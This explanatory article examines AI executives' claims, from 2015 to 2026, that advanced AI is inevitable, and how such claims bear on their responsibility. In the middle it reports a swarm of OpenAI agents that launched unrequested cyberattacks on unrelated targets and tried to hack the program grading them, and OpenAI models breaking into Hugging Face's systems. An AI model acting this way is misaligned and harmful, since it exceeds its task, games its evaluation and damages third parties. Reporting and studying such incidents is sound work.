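# Claims by AI developers that advanced AI is inevitable, and their responsibility for its risks

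## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is inevitable?

People who call advanced AI inevitable are claiming that it, or the danger it brings, will come whatever people choose. Leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made versions of this claim since at least 2015. Many of them have also warned that the same technology could do great harm, possibly to everyone alive. Critics reply that AI exists because particular people keep deciding to build it, and that calling it inevitable draws attention away from those decisions.

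The companies making this claim are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, names the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk runs. Some of them talk openly about building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

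Warnings about advanced AI sometimes appear in the same text as the claim that nobody can stop it. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once, with a decent chance of arriving within one or two years. Much of the essay is about how this could go wrong: AI systems could turn on people, terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons and kill millions, and dictators could use it to seize power. Near the end, Amodei writes that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable".

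When an astronomer reports an asteroid on course for Earth, everyone can go straight to asking what to do about it, because the astronomer didn't launch the asteroid and can't call it back. AI developers, by contrast, are making the thing they warn about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), an article about the January essay, introduced Amodei as "the architect" of the most powerful and popular AI system for business. If an architect says a building may kill people, the obvious reply is that the architect shouldn't build it. Developers answer this objection by claiming that advanced AI is inevitable.

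### Four claims under one word

People use "inevitable" for at least four different claims about AI, and they slide between them:

- The arrival claim is that someone will build advanced AI at some time.
- The pace claim is that someone will build it at about the present speed, and that no one can slow this much.
- The no-difference claim is that it will come equally soon and equally dangerously whether or not this particular company takes part.
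- The danger claim is that the dangers come with the technology itself, and not from how particular people build and release it.

The pace and no-difference claims each imply the arrival claim, since both are claims that advanced AI will arrive on schedule. But the arrival claim doesn't imply any of the others, and it's the easiest of the four to find evidence for.

Whether advanced AI will arrive is a separate question from how soon. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, holds that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. It also suggests that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. These positions are consistent, because a limit could delay superintelligence by twenty years without preventing it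 forever. For someone who mainly wants time to make superintelligence safe, that delay would provide most of the benefit of a ban.

A delay much shorter than twenty years might also matter. By September 2026, Amodei had changed position on pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used it well. Amodei still wasn't asking for a halt. A developer can therefore give up the claim about pace and keep the claim about arrival, as at least one prominent developer did within eight months.

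It is also possible to accept the arrival claim and reject the no-difference claim. In May 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that since it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". (The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages released through a lawsuit between the two and in OpenAI's own posts.) Altman's preference only makes sense if it matters who builds AI, so he was asserting arrival and denying no-difference. A company that presents itself as the careful one more or less has to do the same, because it can't also hold that the result would be just as dangerous without it.

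The claim that it makes no difference whether one company builds powerful AI can be split into a claim about timing and a claim about danger. Amodei made the timing claim in January when he wrote that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", though "nearly" allows for some delay.

No-difference can also be true while the pace claim is false. Suppose five companies are exactly level. If any one quits, the other four hire its staff and rent its data centres, and advanced AI arrives in the same month and is just as dangerous. Each company can then truthfully say that its own participation makes no difference, but a law that bound all five could still delay advanced AI by years. Unilateral restraint, where one company or country slows or stops by itself, fails in this example. Coordinated restraint, where several do so together by agreement or law, might still work,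 so an argument against unilateral restraint is not by itself an argument against coordinated restraint.

Amodei rejects the danger claim. His January essay accepts that advanced AI will arrive but denies that misalignment (roughly, AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and it calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Others hold nearly the reverse view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it under anything like present conditions, called in *Time* in 2023 for shutting the whole enterprise down. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite that article as a pessimistic version of the belief that technology is destiny. This looks like a mistake, because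 people don't campaign to shut down something they think will happen regardless.

One paragraph of Amodei's January essay makes two of the four claims and half of a third, but gives different reasons for them. Amodei makes the arrival claim by writing that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and also makes the pace claim and the timing half of no-difference. For arrival, Amodei points out that the formula for building these systems is very simple, which is a fact about the technology. For pace, Amodei argues that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that there is no meaningful way to enforce a deal with them. That is a claim about politics in early 2026, which may or may not be true, and the simplicity of the formula does little to establish it. In the next paragraph, Amodei allows for a "slight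 moderation" of the pace, saying that democracies could deny chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

There is also a difference between something nobody can prevent and something that would take too great a sacrifice to prevent. OpenAI's 2023 post mainly concerns the second. It says that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A reader could accept both points and still think the sacrifice worthwhile, or think there are less drastic ways. Someone who says "inevitable" when they mean that prevention would take too great a sacrifice has already judged what is worth giving up, and other people might judge differently.

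### Technological determinism

Critics often describe inevitability claims as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, a page on a college wiki, divides this view into two parts: technology follows a predictable path that culture and politics can't alter, and it then organises society around itself. Claims that nobody can stop AI rely mostly on the first part. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark about the second part, that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist.

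Even so, the label is loose. The political scientist Bruce Bimber (1990) found three different ideas going by the name:

- On the nomological (law-like) account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what comes next, and what people want doesn't enter into it.
- On the normative account people do make the choices, but they have come to treat efficiency and productivity as goals that need no defence, so technology looks as if it runs itself.
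- The unintended-consequences account is more modest: inventions have effects that nobody planned and nobody can fully control.

Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserved to be called technological determinism.

Amodei's line about the transistor sounds like a claim about the laws of nature, and so does one of the reasons in OpenAI's 2023 post, that superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". The post's other reasons are that the upsides are enormous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, and more and more groups are trying to build it. These are facts about what people want and can afford, which governments change all the time.

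Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, relies on this point. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", writes Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, because new technologies follow the money and regulation shapes where the money is. This seems right against the nomological version, but it's less decisive against a developer who says that the obstacle is other people. If several countries each fear falling behind, their incentives are man-made but may still be very hard to change. Amodei's January essay similarly describes a "trap" in which AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation struggles to restrain it at all. This is pessimism about people, so pointing out that machines don't have a will of their own doesn't answer it.

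In an essay for the 1994 collection that Smith co-edited, the historian Thomas Hughes proposed the idea of "technological momentum", which falls between the two positions. A young technological system, such as electric power in its first years, is easily shaped by the people and institutions around it. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, expensive equipment, suppliers, customers and habits, which make it harder to redirect. This momentum varies in degree, and people created it, so in principle people can work against it. If Hughes's account fits AI, the claim that nobody can stop AI was less true when Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 than it is now, partly because companies and investors spent a decade acting on it.

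Determinism has long been out of favour among academics who study technology. Garlock, in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's 2001 observation that a lot of scholarship goes into discrediting it. Sally Wyatt (2008), who studies science and technology, made a similar point but added that people outside universities still use determinist ideas, and that scholars should look at what they use them for. She distinguishes determinism as a description of how technology and society relate from determinism as a justification people give for their actions, as when an employer explains layoffs by pointing to new machines.

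One can ask whether the claim "nobody can stop AI" is true, and also what the speaker is using it to do. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since the claim could be very convenient for a developer and also correct.

Several critics focus mostly on how the claim of inevitability is used. Müller and Spielkamp argue that once people assume human-level AI will arrive, it becomes a fixed constraint on every other policy choice, when it should be one outcome among others that a society might promote or avoid. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* applies the point to warnings that present AI as basically out of control, so that the best people can do is adapt and put up guardrails. In a book about companies that profit from personal data, Shoshana Zuboff (2019) coined the name "inevitabilism" for the belief, common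 among technology leaders, that ubiquitous connected computing is coming regardless of what anyone wants. Zuboff saw this belief as an ideology that serves those companies. The organisation scholar Paul Leonardi (2008) writes of a "discourse of inevitability", talk that presents a technological change as bound to happen and so closes off the argument about whether it should.

### Justification, excuse and blame

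Moral philosophers use the word "justification" more narrowly than Wyatt does. For them, someone who offers a justification accepts that they did something and argues that it was right, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong, or at least bad, and argues that they aren't fully to blame. J. L. Austin made this distinction in a 1956 lecture, and most later writers keep some version of it.

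A delivery driver who hits a parked car can illustrate the distinction, along with a few others that matter here:

- If a stranger cut the brakes overnight and the driver had no way of knowing, the driver caused the damage but isn't responsible for it.
- If the driver swerved into the car to avoid a child, the driver is responsible, in the sense of having to answer for the choice, and has a good answer. That's a justification, and no blame follows.
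- If the driver fell asleep because a manager had threatened to fire anyone who refused a twenty-hour shift, the driver shouldn't have been on the road but has an excuse. It may be only a partial one, and some of the blame moves to the manager.
- If the driver was texting, the driver is simply to blame.

Developers can use the inevitability claim as a justification or an excuse, and they often don't specify which. Amodei offers a justification in his September essay, arguing that building AI carefully is better than not building it, which would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. If building it is justified, the developer has nothing to apologise for. A developer who says "we'd rather go slower, but our rivals won't let us" is offering an excuse. That developer has conceded that something is wrong with building at this speed, so it is fair to ask what they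 are doing to remove the pressure. The replaceability argument, that an act is permissible or less blameworthy because someone else would have done it, can serve as either a justification or an excuse.

How much the claim excuses a developer also depends on which form of it the developer relies on. The arrival claim alone excuses very little. Even if somebody will build superintelligence by the end of the century, that is no reason for a particular company to build it this decade. The no-difference claim would excuse much more if it were true, because it concerns the effect of the company's own choice. The danger claim would undercut the most common justification, that careful developers should be the ones to build the technology, because their care wouldn't help if the technology is dangerous however it is built.

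This raises three questions. Is any form of the inevitability claim true? If so, does that reduce the responsibility of the people who build AI? And how does the claim affect the warning about AI's risks that often comes with it?

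## What have AI developers said about whether AI can be stopped?

For years, AI developers asserted that nobody could stop AI and gave little argument for it. In a May 2015 email to Musk, Altman asserted, without giving a reason, that humanity would develop AI whatever anyone did. The proposal that followed was for Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman then ran, to start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn startup-style pay if the project worked. Three months earlier, Altman had written on a personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both the post and the email predate OpenAI. Altman also promised in the email to support regulation, and so presumably thought that governments could influence how AI arrived even if they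 couldn't prevent it.

### From "unstoppable" to four reasons

In the March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and predicted that it would speed up, because smart machines would help people build smarter ones. The essay was mostly about money, and proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and paying the proceeds to every adult American. This plan would give governments a large role in distributing the wealth but hardly any in controlling how fast the technology arrived.

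Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Developers who use this argument rarely call it an excuse. Hinton was also talking about his past work, and wasn't using the argument to defend building more.

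Three weeks later, in its May 2023 post on governing superintelligence, OpenAI finally gave four arguments that the technology would be difficult to stop. First, the upsides are so large that somebody will always want to build it. Second, the cost falls each year, so a ban would have to reach smaller and smaller groups. Third, more groups keep joining in, so any agreement would need more and more signatories. The fourth, that superintelligence is part of the current technological path, mostly restates the claim that it is coming. The post gave this difficulty as one of two "fundamental reasons" for building superintelligence at all, the other being that AI would make the world much better.

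Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like worldwide surveillance. But in the same post they proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could audit developers and restrict what they release. They suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make this workable. Inspectors who can keep every developer below a high limit could probably enforce a low one too, at least while training the best models takes enormous data centres. OpenAI's best counterargument is the falling cost of building AI, because a permanent ban would eventually have to cover much smaller machines. The four reasons therefore make a decent case that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but a weak case that nobody can delay it. OpenAI wasn't really claiming that delay is impossible, since the post also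 suggested limiting how much AI capability could grow each year.

### The bus that nobody can stop

Amodei made a stronger claim than OpenAI had. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that AI progress was "inexorable", driven by forces too strong to stop, but that people could still change what order they build things in, which uses they choose and how they release them. As he put it, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thus presented AI's arrival and pace as inevitable but denied that disaster was, since steering would be pointless if the bus were going to crash either way.

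In his 2025 essay, Amodei feared that very powerful AI would arrive before interpretability researchers could understand what goes on inside AI models. One of his proposals was to keep advanced chips from China, partly so that democracies could use some of their lead for this research. So even in 2025, Amodei wanted to slow AI development in China.

At a Y Combinator event in June 2025, Elon Musk said he had dragged his feet on AI before realising that it was happening whether or not he took part. He said he could either watch or participate, and he preferred to participate. Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking every AI company to pause for six months, and he started xAI the same year.

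Amodei made the fullest argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, dates to 26 January 2026. Only a few paragraphs of the essay concern stopping. Unlike the earlier statements, they cite authoritarian countries, which Amodei expected to keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped "by mutual agreement or regulatory decree". Altman in 2015 and Musk in 2025 considered whether one company's choice matters, while Amodei argued that coordinated restraint also fails unless it includes governments that have no reason to join. If he is right, the pace claim is true for as long as those governments do not join.

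Amodei left room to change his position. In his January essay, he wrote that there is "a decent chance" that much stronger action will eventually be needed, if stronger evidence of imminent danger emerges. This is in tension with his claim that slowing down is untenable. Better evidence of danger might make people want to slow down, but if China's refusal to take part makes slowing down impossible, the evidence would have to persuade China too.

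Anthropic applied similar reasoning to itself a month later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they grow more capable, and earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop training stronger models if the safeguards fell short. The version released in February 2026 dropped that commitment and gave competitors' progress as a reason. The policy argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a stronger claim than saying that a lone pause would make no difference.

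### The summer of 2026

Anthropic's language had changed by June. On 4 June the company published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing" if there were an effective way to do it. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

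Favaro and Clark also described the obstacles to a pause. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheats might take the lead. Favaro and Clark thought none of this was necessarily impossible, and pointed to the treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. But they didn't think the world had the decades it took to build that kind of trust.

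In January, Amodei called a slowdown untenable, partly because there was no way to enforce a deal. In June, Anthropic treated enforcement as a problem that people could work on and promised to research it.

Anthropic's view of acting alone hadn't changed. It wrote that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported Anthropic as saying that slowing down unilaterally would be good, which is close to the opposite of what Favaro and Clark argued.

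OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which called for an international organisation that could coordinate action among the leading developers, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted an organisation rather than just a slowdown because, they wrote, the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They presented the idea as a long-held OpenAI view, which is fair given the 2023 post.

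Still, one of the three main goals in the same text was to build an automated AI researcher, the goal most likely to speed up AI development. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* found the combination awkward, but also noted some softening. In October 2025, OpenAI had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now expected AI to be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by then, alongside people. OpenAI defends the goal by saying that making AI safe is itself a hard research problem, which its researchers will need AI's help to solve.

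Around the same time, Amodei began calling for binding laws. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat like airliners, with compulsory testing and government power to block the release of models that fail. It allows that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps quite soon, if AI comes to look more like nuclear material than an aeroplane. These proposals are not a slowdown as such, but a government that can block releases can affect the pace of development.

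In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. In a comment alongside the statement, Google researcher Stephanie Chan listed DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

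The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, and that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore accepted that the pace can't be controlled, but only as a description of "today". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, put it more starkly in another comment, saying that everyone is in a deadly race, that no one will stop alone, and that survival depends on slowing down together. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

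By August the industry had come to prefer the word "pacing". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it the "more anodyne term" and said that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping.

### "We must slow the pace"

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave two reasons why he had come to support a slowdown.

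One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Similar though milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

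The essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
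- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that's possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated an old warning that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Karpf reported that Altman had also responded favourably. In France, Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, called the essay a reversal of the January position but described its unilateral measures as modest. That seems accurate. Anthropic's only promise that didn't depend on its rivals was to let inspectors in, which makes later agreements easier to verify but doesn't slow AI development.

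Amodei's two reasons, faster self-improvement and a runaway swarm, make a slowdown more valuable but don't address the obstacle described in January. They don't make an authoritarian government more likely to join, and if AI can now improve itself, the reward for racing ahead is greater than before. Yet coordination among companies in democratic countries, which the January essay had raised and dismissed, had become part of the plan. Amodei seems to think the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down somewhat and keep their lead, which is a larger version of the January essay's "slight moderation". Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, quoted the line "we owe it to humanity to try", which implies that the effort is possible but might fail.

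The essay also gave a new reason why Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause. Amodei argued that nobody would have known what to do with extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Amodei compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, Amodei argued, show the behaviours researchers need to study, so extra time is now worth having. This argument is reasonable, but it differs from January's, which was that nobody could bring about a slowdown.

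Other factors may also have influenced the companies. Gibson noted that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had quit Anthropic days earlier and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why its chief executive should decide how fast AI development should go. The leading company does have more to gain from a slowdown that preserves the current rankings. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI welcomed the proposal, since by Karpf's account OpenAI was losing to Anthropic.

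Later that month, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and that the world needs common standards. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had again put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, this time adding "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

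### The statements of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve its next ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version on itself and had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

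Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it's possible to build AI safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

All three reasons are about why stopping would be undesirable. Only the remark about authoritarian states also concerns feasibility, since it assumes, like the January argument, that those states would carry on. If every government agreed to a verified ban, AI's benefits and Amodei's confidence in building it safely would be just as good reasons to oppose the ban. And a company that promises to stop if it ever loses that confidence must think that it can stop its own work.

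The second essay also rejects the danger claim more clearly than any of the other executives do. Amodei wrote that the odds of disaster depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and are not fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", as people sometimes picture them. It follows that Anthropic's existence could lower the risk for everyone, by showing rivals that careful practices are possible and by drawing away their recruits. Amodei admitted that although careful practices spread best from the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In January, Amodei had written that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast without any one company. But if a leading company speeds everyone up, its participation makes some difference to the timing as well as to the danger.

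In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each new threshold of capability, two principles that Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported Altman and Brockman's argument that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

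Altman and Brockman went further in the post than anything else in this record when they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. If every developer kept that commitment and nobody ever found a way to stay in control, superintelligence wouldn't arrive. Altman was now treating "never" as something companies could choose, whereas in his 2015 email he had thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI.

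OpenAI's proposed limits may have little effect in practice. Constantin noted that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes, who writes about technology and education, read the post as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. That's a bit harsh, since OpenAI named a measure and tied the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But the limits have no numbers attached and loosen as safety methods improve, so they don't yet rule anything out.

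### Those who did not turn

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers train their models on, didn't join the calls for a slowdown. He had been arguing with Amodei since at least June 2025, when he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that the way to develop AI safely is to do it in the open. In early 2026, he complained that talk of doom was frightening people away from investing in the work that makes AI safer.

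Huang's position doesn't depend on inevitability, because he has mostly argued that fast progress is good. Amodei spent years arguing that it was dangerous and that nobody could prevent it. Huang therefore had less to retract in 2026, when the danger seemed to grow and preventing fast progress began to look less hopeless. Nvidia also earns more when developers build faster, but some developers' leaders changed their minds even though their companies have large commercial interests in speed too.

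Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thought the November essay didn't go nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought development should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland shares Amodei's view that the US shouldn't let China win, but they disagree about whether anyone has tried hard enough to find out if China would accept a slowdown.

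### What changed in 2026

Between January and September, Amodei and Musk largely abandoned the claim that the pace of AI development can't be slowed. OpenAI had less to change, because it had been proposing a cap on the rate of progress since 2023. But Altman had used the word "unstoppable" in 2021, a very different position from asking for the power to slow development when needed.

The larger the slowdown they have in mind, the more of the claim about pace they have given up. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". Lifland and colleagues estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with a lot of uncertainty either way. Someone who still held the claim could accept a delay that short with little difficulty. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei hoped for in September, would be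 harder to reconcile with it.

AI developers mostly still say that advanced AI will arrive. Amodei still assumes that somebody will build very powerful AI, and that the question is who will build it and how carefully. OpenAI is the one real exception, since it is willing to "never" build superintelligence, but only if building it would mean losing control.

Developers also remained reluctant to stop alone, although OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays of a few weeks without waiting for their rivals. Their plans for longer delays still depend on other companies, a law or another country. But Amodei opposes stopping now mainly because of AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely. People who doubt either can disagree with him without showing that a halt is possible.

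## How do risk statements leave out the people who act?

A developer can make AI sound inevitable without claiming that it is, by describing AI's arrival without saying who builds it. This agentless wording is common in developers' risk statements, but the same developers also state plainly what their companies are doing.

### How the people disappear

The best-known way to leave out the people who act is to use the passive voice without naming them. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", but he didn't say who would hand it over. Readers can spot the omission by adding "by" and a name. Here, "by Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors" fits after "power".

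An active verb can hide people just as well if the technology is its subject. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay predicting a fairly smooth path to superintelligence, begins by saying that "the takeoff has started". Altman later writes that "2025 has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work". Companies, including OpenAI, built and sold those agents. Adding "by" and the companies' names wouldn't work here, because "arrival" describes something the agents do themselves.

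A year later, Altman told a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", roughly the point when AI improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) also quotes him as adding, "I've been waiting for this my whole life". The word "waiting" leaves out that he heads a company that has spent a decade trying to bring the singularity about. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

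Metaphors from nature and growing up have a similar effect. Amodei calls the coming years "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and borrows the phrase "technological adolescence" from a film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. Everyone who lives long enough goes through adolescence at about the same age, without choosing to, and most people survive it. The metaphor therefore suggests that advanced AI will arrive on schedule, and it's mildly reassuring. Altman calls the help that AI gives to AI researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which compares it to a larva that, with enough food, becomes an adult without anyone deciding that it should.

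Amodei also writes that powerful AI could almost be said to "emerge spontaneously" when the right data and enough computing power come together. The "almost" is needed because companies have to collect the data, buy the chips and pay for the electricity. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line. They set up a training process and find out afterwards what the model can do, which is why Amodei compares training to growing something. Developers can therefore be surprised by a model, but they still decide to train it. A description of AI as something grown can still name the developer, just as people say that a farmer grew wheat.

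At a US Senate hearing, William Dally of Nvidia said that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) cites this as an example of industry witnesses presenting AI as unavoidable. Dally's reason was that anyone can get the algorithms. That is decent evidence that AI has already arrived, but running those algorithms at scale also requires chips, and Nvidia decides whom to sell its chips to, within the limits of export law.

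It is harder to tell who "we" refers to. In Amodei's essay it sometimes means the species, as in "when we first learned to control fire", and sometimes Anthropic, as when he describes the filters against bioweapons that "we regularly upgrade". In other sentences it could mean either. He believes that "if we act decisively and carefully, the risks can be overcome", but Anthropic, the US government and the human race could do very different things about the risks. Altman writes that nobody knows how far beyond human intelligence "we can go, but we are about to find out". His "we" doesn't distinguish the few thousand people doing that work from everyone else it affects.

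Turning an action into a noun can also leave out the people who act. A sentence can mention "the race", for example, without saying who is racing. Amodei expects "the intensity of the race" to make it harder to focus on the risk that AI systems turn on people. He says in the same sentence that the race is between AI companies, so this would mean that companies, possibly including his own, will focus less on that risk because they are in a hurry. Altman's prediction that "The rate of technological progress will keep accelerating" doesn't say who makes the progress. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), an analysis of research papers about generative AI in universities, found that such nouns mattered more than passives. "Governance is needed", for example, leaves open who would call the meetings, pay for them or enforce the rules.

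### One sentence rewritten

Amodei's sentence about power has a second half, in which he calls it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield that power. With the agents named, the whole sentence might read:

> Anthropic, which I run, is trying to build AI of almost unimaginable power. So are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and several companies in China. These companies will control it first and sell access to it. I don't know whether lawmakers, voters and the companies themselves are mature enough to use it well.

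This version commits Amodei to several things that the original didn't:

- A small number of companies are doing this, and his is one of them. The original could be true if Anthropic didn't exist.
- The companies are trying, so they might fail, and they might stop. "About to be" treats the outcome as settled.
- The power goes to the companies first. In the original it goes to "humanity", although later in the essay Amodei names AI companies as a danger in their own right, because they control huge data centres and could use their products to manipulate millions of people.
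- Amodei is going ahead without knowing whether anyone can handle the result. In the original, the doubt is about how mature humanity is. In the rewritten version it's about a decision he has made, and the obvious next question is why he made it.

The rewrite doesn't imply that he did anything wrong. He could reply that other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast without Anthropic, as he argues near the end of the essay. He would probably accept most of the rewrite, since he admits nearly all of it somewhere in the essay.

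Rewriting also requires choosing whom to name, and each choice spreads the responsibility differently. Someone else might have named the investors, the chip makers or the governments that let companies build the data centres. Naming only Anthropic would have been more misleading than the original, because no single company is giving humanity this power.

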